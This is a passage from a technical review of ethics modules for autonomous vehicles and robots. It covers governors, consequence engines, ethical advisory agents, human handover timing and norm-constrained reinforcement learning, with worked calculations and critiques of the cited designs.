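In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrapped a similar component around a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme. Each of the component's nine rules has a default response and can have exceptions, and the last exception that applies takes priority. If a patient stops exercising, the robot normally waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead, and if the exercises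 have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The rules can set deadlines and give the robot a fallback response if it misses one. Engineers can add or remove rules without rewriting the robot's other software. De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real robot, and report that it added negligible running time. But the robot waits a minute between exercises, and the same delay may not be negligible for a car.

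Other researchers have replaced written rules with a trained model, so far with poor results. In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) trained a language model to judge from a written description whether a task is unsafe. When the risk score is high, their simulated robot arm moves to a safe pose. The model missed 419 of 1,285 ethically sensitive cases, about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones. Its written input was also easier to judge than the sensor data a car's governor would have to use.

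### The consequence engine

A governor can reject a bad option without identifying the best one. An arbiter compares the options and returns a score or ranking. The consequence engine, which Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, does this by simulating what each option would do to the robot and to people nearby:

1. A tracking system supplies the current positions and movements of the robot and the people.
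2. The engine simulates the robot carrying out each possible action while the people continue on their way.
3. It scores the danger to the robot and to each person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.
4. If a person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action that is least dangerous for the person.
5. It passes the result to the robot's controller, which carries out the action.

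In their example, a robot and a person are both near a hole, and the person is about to walk into it:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Moving ahead and right causes a low-speed collision but stops the person from falling in. The engine selects this move even though standing still would be safe for the robot. A car could not use the same logic unchanged, because danger to the car is also danger to its passengers.

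Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole. One e-puck had the engine, and others without it played the people. The engine ran on a laptop every half second, using a simulator about 600 times faster than real time. Looking 10 seconds ahead, it could therefore test

600 × 0.5 / 10 = 30 actions

in each cycle. Alone, the robot avoided the hole in every run. When one "person" was heading for the hole, the robot always got close enough to trigger that e-puck's own collision avoidance and turn it away.

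The researchers then sent two "people" towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time, including both 9 per cent of the time, and saved nobody in the other 42 per cent. The engine started afresh every half second and nothing in it favoured either person, so the robot could turn towards one, then the other, and reach neither. In *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) describes one failed run as showing "really great dithering".

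Most of the successes were luck, because small differences in starting time or position made the engine detect danger to one "person" first, and the robot went to that one. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing, but left it out because they thought the choice should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Tossing a coin and sticking to the result would probably have saved somebody more often. Similarly, a car that alternates between pulling out and dropping back can be more dangerous than one that sticks to either, so a builder needs a rule for ties and a penalty for changing course.

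Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to Nao humanoid robots, one of which again played a person. The module ran about once a second and considered no more than five destinations, to avoid delaying the robot. In four experiments, the robot:

- avoided a dangerous place when nobody had ordered it to go there;
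- went there when ordered to;
- stopped the "person" from reaching a dangerous place;
- put off obeying an order until it had done so.

This version imposed a choice only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which prevents switching over trivial differences. But it would not solve the problem of two people in danger, because the module would impose neither rescue if both scored the same.

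In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine as a filter, partly so that they could prove things about it. As in a strict priority order, the filter keeps only the most ethical actions, and the robot then chooses whichever of those brings it closest to its goal. In their simulation on a 25-square grid, the robot still could not save everyone, because it could move only in straight lines and the hole was sometimes in the way.

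### Modules that propose options

Dennis and Fisher call a module *reactive* if it only vetoes or ranks what the other software proposes, and *proactive* if it can suggest something else. A reactive module can't choose an action that the other software doesn't propose. The e-puck engine got around this limit by testing every point on a small grid, but a car has far too many possible trajectories for that. In the first humanoid version, the robot's controller generated the useful rescue positions, so part of the ethics was in the controller rather than in the module meant to contain it.

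Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, moved this work into the module. The controller sends its proposed tasks to the module, which simulates them. If every task would let the person get too close to danger, the module generates three more. The first is to move to the earliest point on the person's predicted path that the robot can reach in time, and the others are to move to points further along. The module simulates these too, selects the best task and returns it to the controller. It also logs the options, their scores and the rules it applied.

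In tests on Nao robots, the module followed its rules, though Bremner and colleagues report only one representative run of each experiment. In one run, the simulation's estimates of the robots' walking times were wrong, and the rescuing robot arrived from the side. The rescue still succeeded because the module recalculated about once a second. When the researchers added a rule that favoured arriving early and waiting, the robot met the "person" directly on the path, but closer to the danger.

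Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that their method of generating options does not generalise well, because it relies on walking into someone's path. A car's module would need different suggestions, such as dropping back to 20 metres so that the cyclist feels less pressure, or waiting for a wider stretch of road. The planner would have to check that the car can physically carry out each one.

The module selects nothing if its comparisons go round in a circle. A builder could cause this by accident by treating gaps as equal when they differ by less than 10 centimetres:

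| Option | Missing gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 17 s |
| B | 8 cm | 10 s |
| C | 16 cm | 3 s |

B ranks above A because their gaps count as equal and B is quicker. C ranks above B for the same reason. But A ranks above C, because their gaps differ by 16 centimetres, which is too much to ignore. Bremner and colleagues avoid this circle by comparing each option with a fixed threshold, so that all the options that are good enough count as equal.

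### An arbiter with several sources of evidence

Simulation works well for predicting collisions, but Dennis and Fisher doubt that it can reveal threats to someone's privacy or free will. They propose an arbiter that receives input from several *evidential reasoners*, components that turn sensor data into ethically relevant facts. Each reasoner covers one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, and can use any suitable method. The driving software would send its options to the arbiter, the reasoners would assess them, and the arbiter would apply its principles to the assessments and send back the result.

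Suppose the planner proposes either following the cyclist or passing. A collision reasoner reports that the sensors have confirmed 240 metres of empty road, while the pass needs 267. A legal reasoner reports a solid line, and a comfort reasoner reports that the car has been close behind the cyclist for two minutes. The arbiter rejects the pass because the confirmed empty road is 27 metres too short, and it can log that reason without rewording it.

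Dennis and Fisher divide the practical demands between the parts:

- *Speed.* The reasoners have to assess the situation in real time. The arbiter has less data to process, but its logic must be efficient.
- *Explanation.* The arbiter balances the principles, so an inspector can find the reasons for a decision there. Its program states which conclusions follow from which facts, and leaves out most of the detail about how the computer gets there.
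- *Proof.* Engineers can verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. A proof might show that it never approves a pass with too little empty road, but not that the 240 metres is correct.

This was a proposal, and Dennis and Fisher state that the architecture does not solve any of these problems by itself. They also leave open what should count as a single feature. For instance, if the safety reasoner and the comfort reasoner both penalise the same near miss, the arbiter counts it twice.

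The builder would need to set a default for each reasoner, to be used when that reasoner fails or misses its deadline. If the collision reasoner returns no result, the arbiter should treat the oncoming lane as occupied. The arbiter can briefly ignore comfort if the comfort reasoner returns no result, and still make a reasonable choice.

### Advice that the planner can refuse

An adviser has the least authority, because the planner can ignore its recommendations. A supervisor that requests a new plan from the planner, as in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, has a little more. An adviser's failure does the least immediate harm, but it is easy to miss. If the adviser sends messages only when it detects a problem, the planner cannot distinguish a broken adviser from one that has found no problems. A regular signal that the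 adviser is working would solve this.

### How much time a module has

Dennis and Fisher observe that software advising a committee may have minutes to reason, whereas a consequence engine has to react quickly enough to prevent an accident. The laboratory robots moved slowly, which made this easier. The first Nao rescuer had a top speed of about 0.08 metres per second, so it moved at most about 8 centimetres during its module's one-second cycle. A car at 50 km/h moves about 14 metres in that time.

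A shorter cycle leaves time for fewer options. If a planner updates ten times a second and a pass takes eight seconds, a simulator as fast as the one in the e-puck experiments could test only

600 × 0.1 / 8 = 7.5

options per update, or seven complete ones. Simulating traffic in detail would probably be slower. Vanderelst and Winfield's few destinations are therefore a better model for a car than the e-puck's 30 grid points, provided that the planner chooses a varied set.

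An approval can also be wrong because it is out of date. While the car is passing the cyclist, it and an oncoming vehicle could approach each other at 33 metres per second, so passing safely on information one second old would require that information to show 300 metres of empty road instead of 267. Every message from the module should therefore include the time of the sensor data it is based on, and the planner should discard messages that are too old.

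The module can run more slowly than the planner if it judges decisions that last longer. Vanderelst and Winfield divide robot control into goals, tasks and movements, and think an ethics module could check all three. In a car, these correspond roughly to the route, the behaviour and the trajectory. A module that runs once a second could decide whether passing the cyclist is acceptable, since that choice lasts several seconds. It could not check whether each new trajectory leaves the cyclist enough room, so the builder would need to add a simple governor that enforces a fixed minimum gap at every update.

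### Separate or built in

A separate module is easier to inspect and replace than an integrated one. It can also stop an action just before the robot carries it out, which is one reason Vanderelst and Winfield favour it. They accept that an integrated design could also work, since people probably make ethical decisions with the same mental processes they use for other decisions. A manufacturer that replaces a separate module when the law changes would still have to test how the new one works with the planner.

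A separate module still depends on the planner, which supplies its options. Even a module that proposes its own options needs the planner to turn them into trajectories. Before relying on a separate module, a builder should therefore record the options the planner generates in a range of encounters and check whether they usually include an acceptable one.

The module may also share the planner's mistakes about what is on the road. The laboratory experiments avoided this problem. External tracking systems located the robots in the e-puck and Nao tests, and Arkin's team assumed that the robot could identify what it was looking at. In their 2019 survey, Winfield and colleagues warn that even in controlled environments it is hard for a machine to perceive that a person is at risk, and from what.

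Suppose the car's perception misses an oncoming motorcycle once in 1,000 passes. If the governor reads the same list of objects as the planner, it will miss the same motorcycles and approve those passes, however good its principles are. If it also has its own radar, which misses one motorcycle in 100 for unrelated reasons, both systems will miss the motorcycle only once in 100,000 passes. Heavy rain could affect both sensors at once, so the real improvement would be smaller. A second sensor costs money, but it needs to cover only the few facts that could make an approval deadly, such as whether the oncoming lane is empty.

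## Sending advice to the driving software and to the human

A car can tolerate more mistakes from an advisory module than from a governor, because the driving software can refuse a bad recommendation. But the software can also refuse a good one, so the builder has to decide when to let it refuse, who else receives the advice, and what the car does in the meantime. Two designs for road vehicles address these decisions in some detail. One recommends actions and calls on a human when it cannot choose, while the other only detects when the planner's trajectory needs replacing. Researchers have tried both only in simulation.

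### The ethical agent

*An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021) proposes a system for road junctions made up of a driving program, a separate program called the ethical agent, and a human who can take over. The ethical agent monitors the road and the driving program. It stores the rules of the road, a set of plans, and beliefs such as "the light is green" or "no road user will come to harm".

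The agent gives each plan one utility, which depends on what the plan would bring about:

| Result | Utility |
|---|---|
| Other road users are safe | 10 |
| The car's passengers are safe | 10 |
| The car has obeyed the traffic rules | 9 |
| Minor damage to the car | −1 |
| Minor damage to something else, such as a traffic sign | −2 |

It then recommends the plan with the higher utility in a message with five fields: the sender, the receiver, the place, the recommended actions and the utilities used to choose them.

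In one of the paper's two examples, the car has a green light, a pedestrian is hurrying across the junction, and nothing is behind the car. Braking keeps the pedestrian safe, which is worth 10, and driving on obeys the signal, which is worth 9. The message is therefore, in simplified form:

(ethical agent, driving program, junction 2, brake, 10)

Alves and colleagues count stopping at a green light as breaking a traffic rule. This is a strange reading, since a green light normally permits drivers to go but doesn't require them to. However, it lets Alves and colleagues show the agent putting safety above the rules.

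The utilities work as a ranking. Each plan has only one, and the agent checks only which is larger, so replacing 10, 9, −1 and −2 with 4, 3, 2 and 1 would change nothing. Treating them as amounts and adding them up could produce dangerous advice. In the paper's other example, the pedestrian is crossing and another car is close behind. Braking protects the pedestrian but may cause a rear-end collision, while driving on protects the passengers. If the agent added up everything a plan achieved, driving on would score 10 + 9 = 19 for safe passengers and an obeyed signal, against 10 for braking, so the agent would recommend driving on and hitting the pedestrian.

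When each plan has a single utility, both plans get a utility of 10. The agent can then try another plan. If it doesn't, it warns the human and tells the driving program to begin a handover, while the pedestrian is still crossing.

### How long a handover takes

A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop in about two seconds under hard braking, but the average driver takes longer than that to begin steering or braking after a request to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, and cite an analysis of 520 sets of takeovers in which the average time to the driver's first deliberate input was 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in real cars have sometimes been faster than those in simulators, with averages of 0.83 to 3.10 seconds in records from four manufacturers.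 The distribution is skewed, so a fair number of drivers take much longer than the average.

A driver who has touched the brake still has to work out what is happening and respond. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 people in a simulator at 100 km/h. The car asked them to take control seven seconds before it would reach a crash ahead, and they had to change lanes to avoid it. Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, and denser traffic made them brake and steer more sharply. They did best when they had five or six seconds left after taking control.

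The study proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. For the average driver this comes to

2.72 + 6.35 = 9.07 seconds

which is close to the 10 seconds that Mercedes-Benz has given its drivers. The rule has an awkward jump, however. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, while a slightly slower one with 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A builder should adjust it so that slower drivers never get less time. Asking very early is not a complete solution either, because drivers may take the request for a false alarm.

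A car at 50 km/h travels 125 metres in nine seconds. If the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the car should brake, and the human can take control afterwards. The German ethics guidelines that Alves and colleagues cite also require a vehicle to reach a safe condition by itself in an emergency, which supports braking more than a handover.

The tie also comes partly from the scale, which gives "safe" 10 points whether the alternative is a bruise or a death, and whether the danger is likely or remote. A pedestrian hit at 50 km/h will usually be hurt much more severely than belted passengers in a rear-end collision, so a scale that included severity would seldom produce this tie.

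Asking a human makes more sense when the decision can wait. A car behind a cyclist can keep following for ten seconds while a passenger decides whether it should pass. A builder could set a time limit for answering, let the module consult a human only if the car can safely continue what it is doing until then, and have the car continue if nobody answers.

### A later implementation

The 2021 paper had no working program. Yamazaki (2026) built one for *Implementação de agentes éticos na resolução de conflitos envolvendo veículos autônomos*, an undergraduate thesis supervised by Alves. The implementation has separate programs for the driving, the ethics and the human. Yamazaki ran it on six junction scenarios by entering facts such as "pedestrian present" as numbers, without a traffic simulator or sensors.

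When a pedestrian is in front of the car and the light is green, the ethical agent scores braking 9, swerving 6 and continuing −1. The agent may act on its own only if the best action's score beats the second best by a set margin, which is 0.5 for an obstacle, 1 for a pedestrian and 4 for a pedestrian in a school zone. These margins are Yamazaki's version of a *moral operational design domain*, an idea in *Meaningful human control* (2021). An operational design domain is the set of road and weather conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work, and the moral version adds the values and norms that the vehicle must respect in those conditions.

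In the school zone, braking is ahead by only 3, so the agent refers the decision to the human even though the right answer is obvious. The higher margin was supposed to add caution where children are about, but it adds a delay instead. The driving program compensates by stopping the car while it waits. That is sensible in the school zone, but when a car is close behind, it defeats the purpose of the handover, because the car has already taken one of the two options the human is supposed to choose between.

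The "human" in the experiments was a script that always braked for pedestrians. The experiments therefore test whether each message reaches the right program, but not whether a person could respond in time.

### Scoring human reasons

The other design sends its advice only to the planner. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, draws on the philosophical idea of *meaningful human control*. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) sets out two conditions for such control. Under the *tracking* condition, an automated system must respond to the reasons of the relevant people. Under the *tracing* condition, responsibility for the system's actions must be traceable to at least one human.

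The supervisor applies the tracking condition to a car behind a cyclist. It scores the reasons of three stakeholders from 0 to 1. The policymaker wants the car to obey the lane rules, the cyclist wants safety and comfort, and the driver wants to arrive quickly. If any score falls below 0.7, the supervisor signals the planner to find a new trajectory.

Each score stays at 1 until the car exceeds some tolerance, and then falls as

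R = e^(−0.2x)

where x is the excess in metres or seconds. It reaches 0.7 when x = −ln(0.7) / 0.2 ≈ 1.8. For the driver, x is the time beyond ten seconds that the car has spent within 12 metres of the cyclist, so the score reaches 0.7 after about 11.8 seconds. The same calculation gives the other limits, after correcting a sign in one formula:

| Reason | When the score starts to fall | When it reaches 0.7 |
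|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: lane rules | The car crosses the centre line | 1.8 m across |
| Cyclist: safety | The car comes within 8 m | 6.2 m away |
| Cyclist: comfort | The car has been within 8 m for 5 s in total | 6.8 s in total |
| Driver: time | The car has been within 12 m for 10 s in total | 11.8 s in total |

The cyclist's overall score is the safety score multiplied by the comfort score, so it can reach 0.7 sooner than either part.

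Suryana and colleagues simulated one encounter with and without the supervisor. Without it, the car stopped and started behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score triggered a new plan at 11.5 seconds, and the car passed the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The trigger came slightly earlier than the formula allows, since the score cannot be below 0.74 at that point.

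Passing saved the 17 seconds, and a timer set to 11.5 seconds would have saved just as much. To show an advantage over a timer, the supervisor would have to do better in encounters where waiting is sometimes right, but this simulation included only one encounter.

### Problems with the scores

The paper prints the cyclist's safety score as

R = 1 / e^(0.2(d − 8))

for a distance d of 8 metres or less. At 4 metres this gives about 2.2, although no score is supposed to exceed 1, and the score keeps rising as the car gets closer. The sign in the exponent seems to be wrong. Reversing it gives 0.45 at 4 metres. The program probably used the correct version, because Suryana and colleagues report that the scores fell when the car was close to the cyclist.

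A supervisor built with the printed formula would allow tailgating. If the car stayed 4 metres behind the cyclist, the inflated safety score would offset the cyclist's discomfort and keep the overall score from falling below 0.7 for about 10.8 seconds. With the corrected formula, the overall score is below 0.7 from the start.

Even with the sign corrected, the advised manoeuvre also breaches the thresholds. No pass on an ordinary road leaves the cyclist 6.2 metres of room, so every pass takes the cyclist's score below 0.7. If the car moves more than 1.8 metres across the centre line, the policymaker's score falls below 0.7 as well. The driver's score also stays low until the car is 12 metres clear of the cyclist. Implemented literally, the design would trigger a new plan at every time step during the pass, when changing course is most dangerous. The builder could suspend this trigger once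 the car has begun to pass, and keep collision avoidance and the plan for abandoning the manoeuvre active.

The supervisor doesn't specify the new plan. The planner normally applies a high penalty to areas that traffic rules prohibit, and Suryana and colleagues suggest lowering it temporarily after a trigger so that the planner can consider the oncoming lane. This makes sense when the driver or the cyclist has waited too long. But if the policymaker's score caused the trigger because the car was already across the line, the same change would reduce the penalty for staying there. The response should therefore depend on whose score has fallen.

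Suryana and colleagues state that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between values, and they leave the choice between trajectories to future work. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a related method for evaluating trajectories. Suryana and colleagues also suggest that planners could look for trajectories that maximise the scores, but the present formulas would reward a useless one. If the car stays in its lane and follows the cyclist at 13 metres, it is beyond both the 8-metre threshold and the 12-metre threshold used for the driver's score, so all the scores are 1 however long the journey takes. The driver's score measures time spent close to a bicycle, but the driver minds the delay. A builder could replace this measure with the difference between the expected arrival time and the arrival time on a clear road.

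Setting the constants equal is also a judgement, because every score then falls at the same rate and 1.8 metres across the line counts as much as 1.8 seconds of extra waiting. Suryana and colleagues took the distance and time tolerances from studies of cyclists and drivers, and note that the rates and thresholds are adjustable. Before using them, a builder would need to ask whether anyone accepts this trade-off between distance and waiting time.

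### When the software may refuse

In an earlier version of the ethical agent, Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *First steps towards an Ethical Agent for checking decision and behaviour*, gave the driving program little freedom to refuse. They proposed four laws modelled on Asimov's:

1. The driving program must not take an action that it believes may harm a road user.
2. It must follow the junction rules unless this conflicts with the first law.
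3. It must obey the ethical agent unless this conflicts with the first two laws.
4. The ethical agent must warn the human if every available action breaks one of those laws.

These laws would not help the cyclist much. Crossing a solid line to make the cyclist feel less pressured breaks a traffic rule, so the driving program has to reject an order to do it unless discomfort counts as harm.

At the other extreme, the 2021 design lets the driving program accept a recommendation, dismiss it, or ask the ethical agent for a different one by returning a message with question marks in the fields for actions and utilities. Alves and colleagues explain why it might ask, for instance because the recommendation would lead to a conflict, but they set no limits on when it may refuse. A manufacturer could therefore program it to reject any advice that would slow the journey.

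Yamazaki's driving program applies fixed tests to the advice it receives. For example, it accepts advice to swerve only if there is an obstacle ahead and no pedestrian or other vehicle in the way. In one scenario, an obstacle blocked the lane and another vehicle was alongside. The ethical agent scored swerving at 6.5 and braking at 6, so it recommended swerving. The driving program rejected the advice because of the vehicle alongside and asked for an alternative, and the agent recommended braking.

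This refusal prevented a collision, but it had little to do with ethics. The ethical agent had also received the information about the vehicle alongside, but its formula for swerving didn't use it. The driving program then carried out the second recommendation without testing it, so the refusal procedure would not have stopped that recommendation if it had also been dangerous.

A builder could allow refusals on a short list of grounds:

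- The car cannot physically carry out the recommendation.
- It would break a hard constraint.
- It relies on old information, or on something that the driving software's own sensors contradict.

Delay should not be on the list, because the module has already accounted for it. The software should apply the same tests to every alternative it receives. It also needs a limit on how often it can request another, since the car keeps moving in the meantime.

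### Answering for refused advice

The ethical agent's message format has no field for the time or for the reason behind a refusal, and an investigator would need both. Suppose a car stays behind a cyclist for five minutes, and the cyclist swerves and falls while trying to get away from it. A useful log might record that the module recommended passing at 14:02:07, based on 280 metres of clear road, and that the planner refused half a second later because its radar had detected a motorcycle at 190 metres. It should also record what the car did next.

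If there was no motorcycle, the fault lies with the radar or the software that interprets it. If there was one, the planner's refusal was correct, and the investigator can ask why the module missed the motorcycle. Without the reason for the refusal, the company that supplied the module can blame the company that supplied the planner, and neither can prove its case.

Tracing responsibility is difficult even with a good log. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* points out that responsibility for automated driving may be spread among governments, regulators, manufacturers and the driver. A reasonable default is to hold the manufacturer of the whole vehicle responsible for any refusal without a recorded reason, because the manufacturer decided how to connect the two components and can recover the cost from its suppliers.

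The driver should not be held responsible by default, because a system that hands over control two seconds before a collision leaves the driver formally in charge but with almost no chance to prevent it. The log should therefore record when the takeover request began. The manufacturer could remain responsible until the driver has had the full nine or ten seconds to respond, unless the driver deliberately takes control sooner.

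Yamazaki's program sends a record of each decision to the human's program, which issues an alert when the driving program does not follow the advice. One alert may mean little, but if driving programs across a fleet reject the same recommendation thousands of times for the same reason, one of the two components probably has a fault. Someone outside the company also needs to see how often this happens. Alves and colleagues asked whether a public agency should regulate the ethical agent, whether it should work like a black box, and who would have access, but did not answer these questions.

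### How often to interrupt

The builder can set the supervisor's thresholds to control how often it calls for a new plan. A low threshold delays the call, and a high one requires more computing. In the cyclist example, the driver's score falls to 0.9 after 10.5 seconds and to 0.5 after 13.5 seconds, so moving the threshold across that range changes the timing by only three seconds. The ten-second tolerance matters more, and a builder should spend more effort on getting it right.

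Stop-and-go following can also switch the advice on and off. The driver's score jumps back to 1 when the gap exceeds 12 metres, but the accumulated time does not reset, so the score drops back to its old value as soon as the car closes the gap by a metre. The supervisor could wait until the score has been low for a second or two before interrupting the planner.

Frequent interruptions use some of a computer's processing time, but they change how people respond. A passenger who has to approve every overtaking manoeuvre will probably start approving them without looking. It would be better to ask once, before the journey, how long the passenger will wait, and to save questions during the journey for cases the answer does not cover. A driver who has to be ready to take over should get few requests, because unnecessary requests make later ones easier to ignore.

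### Taking control from a human

Control can also pass from a human who is driving badly to the vehicle. Narayanan simulated a module that decides when this is justified. It calculates how strongly the distance to the vehicle in front, the car's position in its lane and its speed each belong to a "high risk" and a "low risk" category. One part of the module assesses whether taking control is right, as a matter of duty, and another assesses whether it is good, considering the effect on the driver's autonomy. A third combines the two assessments.

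The principles cover only the extremes. Taking control is right and good if all three readings are high risk, and wrong and bad if all three are low risk. Narayanan chose these principles because nobody would dispute them, but they leave out some obvious emergencies. If a driver is heading for the back of a truck at 80 mph, perfectly centred in the lane, the distance and speed are high risk but the lane position is low risk, so neither principle applies. The output is then exactly halfway between taking control and leaving it with the driver. A builder would need to add principles under which one serious danger is enough to justify taking control.

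In the simulation, the three readings rose and fell in cycles. The module recommended taking control in 61 of 308 samples, recommended against it in 227 and was inconclusive in 20. Narayanan suggests using the same limits to hand control back once the readings return to the low-risk range. But the readings describe only the car. If the car took over because the driver had fallen asleep, a long gap and a well-centred car do not mean the driver is awake. The module should also monitor the driver and allow the same nine or ten seconds as in any other handover.

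Santoni de Sio and Fossa point out that automation can support human autonomy as well as restrict it. A driver who dozes off presumably wants the car to intervene, whereas one speeding to a hospital does not. The case for intervening is strongest when other people are in danger and the driver has no time to react. If there is time, the car can warn the driver first. It can also use haptic shared control, one of the two arrangements compared in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, in which the car and the driver steer together. The driver feels the car's advice as a force on the wheel and can quickly refuse it by pushing back.

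### One adviser for several vehicles

Alves and colleagues separated the ethical agent from the driving program partly so that one agent could later advise several vehicles. They left open how to resolve conflicts between the agent's recommendations. Yamazaki tested only one vehicle. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) builds on a formal model of conflict to identify clashes between values during design, validation and operation.

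Two cars might approach each other on a narrow road, each behind a cyclist. If the adviser assesses each car separately and assumes that the other will stay in its lane, it may advise both to pass, and they could collide head-on. It therefore has to compare plans for both cars together, in which one goes first or both wait.

The ethical agent's utility would be 10 whether car A or car B went first, because everyone is safe either way. The original design would then start a handover in both cars. A fixed rule is better here, such as giving priority to the car that has waited longer. Minimising the passengers' total waiting time could leave a car with one person waiting a long time on a busy bus route, because a bus with 30 people would always go first.

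Allowing vehicles to refuse advice is more dangerous when two are involved. If the adviser tells vehicle A to pass and vehicle B to wait, and B refuses, the advice to A is no longer safe. The adviser should get B's acceptance before advising A, and B should not be able to withdraw until A is back in its lane, except to avoid a collision. If B doesn't reply, both cars keep following. A must still check the road with its own sensors, because a human driver who hasn't received any advice may be coming the other way.

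Somebody also has to run the adviser, and a manufacturer would have a reason to let its own customers go first or to sell priority. Each car's log would look reasonable on its own, since every wait would have a safety reason. To detect the bias, a regulator would have to compare waiting times across many encounters between different makes of car.

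## Advising vehicles whose driving is learned

End-to-end driving software may not give an ethics module any plans to rank, and nobody can tell from the numbers inside its neural network why it stayed behind a cyclist. A builder can still check what the software does, and can also intervene earlier, while it is learning. Researchers have tried the learning methods below only in games and simple simulations.

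### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its own actions. At each step it observes a *state*, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the cyclist, and takes an *action*, such as following or pulling out. It receives a *reward*, a number that is higher for better results. Over many steps it learns a *policy*, which selects an action in each state to collect as much reward as possible over time.

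A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. After each action, the program corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action a′ available in that state. The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If the estimate for passing is 60, the value calculated from the latest experience is 80, and α is 0.05, the new estimate is 61.

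The estimates give an ethics module something to work with, because they rank the available actions. They don't explain the ranking.

### Three places to attach the principles

An engineer can block a learning system's actions while it runs, add a moral judgement to its reward during training, or have it learn a separate estimate of how many norms each action will break.

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues built a *normative supervisor*, which blocks actions that break a set of norms. It translates the norms and the current state into logical statements, and a theorem prover works out which actions are forbidden. The learner chooses from the rest. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor recommends the actions that violate the norms least.

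Alcaraz and colleagues instead changed the learner's reward in *AJAR* (2023), which they applied to sharing energy in a smart grid. Each of several judging programs represents one moral value and contains arguments for and against the learner's latest action. Some arguments defeat others, and one way to score the action is to divide the number of undefeated arguments in its favour by the number of all undefeated arguments, so one in favour and two against gives 1/3. AJAR then combines the judges' scores with the reward for the task.

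If the program averages the task reward with a judge's score, a large enough task reward can outweigh a bad judgement. Suppose a single judge gives 1 for lawful driving and 0 for unlawful driving. Following a cyclist earns a task reward of 0.2, for an average of 0.6. Passing illegally for a task reward of 0.9 averages only 0.45, but if the time saved raises the task reward to 1.5, the average is 0.75 and the car learns to break the law. Setting the reward to 0 after a violation doesn't work either, because a reward of −5 would rise to 0 and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

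*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes a design in which a judge corrects the learner's reasons instead of its score. In the paper's running example, an agent on a bridge may have to choose between hurrying to rescue someone from the water and taking care not to push someone else in. The judge's feedback teaches the agent which reason takes priority.

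*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) keeps violations separate from the reward. During training, the supervisor only reports whether an action breaks a norm, and the learner builds a second set of estimates for violations. It can then choose the actions with the fewest expected violations and, among those, the one with the highest expected reward. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty for a violation does not affect which policies count as compliant, since multiplying every penalty by 100 multiplies all the violation totals by 100 and leaves their order unchanged.

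The tests used a small version of Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets and avoids a ghost. At times the player can also eat the ghost for 200 extra points. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent and defined eating a ghost as eating a person, which is not benevolent. After 9,000 training games, Neufeld ran 1,000 test games with and without the filter:

| Training | Filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
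|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Reward only | On | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Reward and norms | Off | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Reward and norms | On | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter prevented violations, but it made a learner that had never trained with the norms play very badly. Neufeld compares this to a car that finds out a road is private only when it gets there, and has to turn back. A car trained only to save time might likewise drive up close behind a cyclist and repeatedly try to pull out, with the filter blocking each attempt.

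Training with the norms solved most of this problem, but the learner still ate one ghost in every seven games. The filter then prevented nearly all of these violations, so a permitted action must usually have been available that the learner had failed to choose. A vehicle would therefore need both the training and the filter.

Neufeld's method has trouble with duties that apply only after another duty has been broken. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian and, if it doesn't stop, must at least slow down. The learning software gets the same penalty for slowing down as for driving on at full speed, so the penalty doesn't teach it to slow down.

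### How π-NoCCHIO judges a taxi

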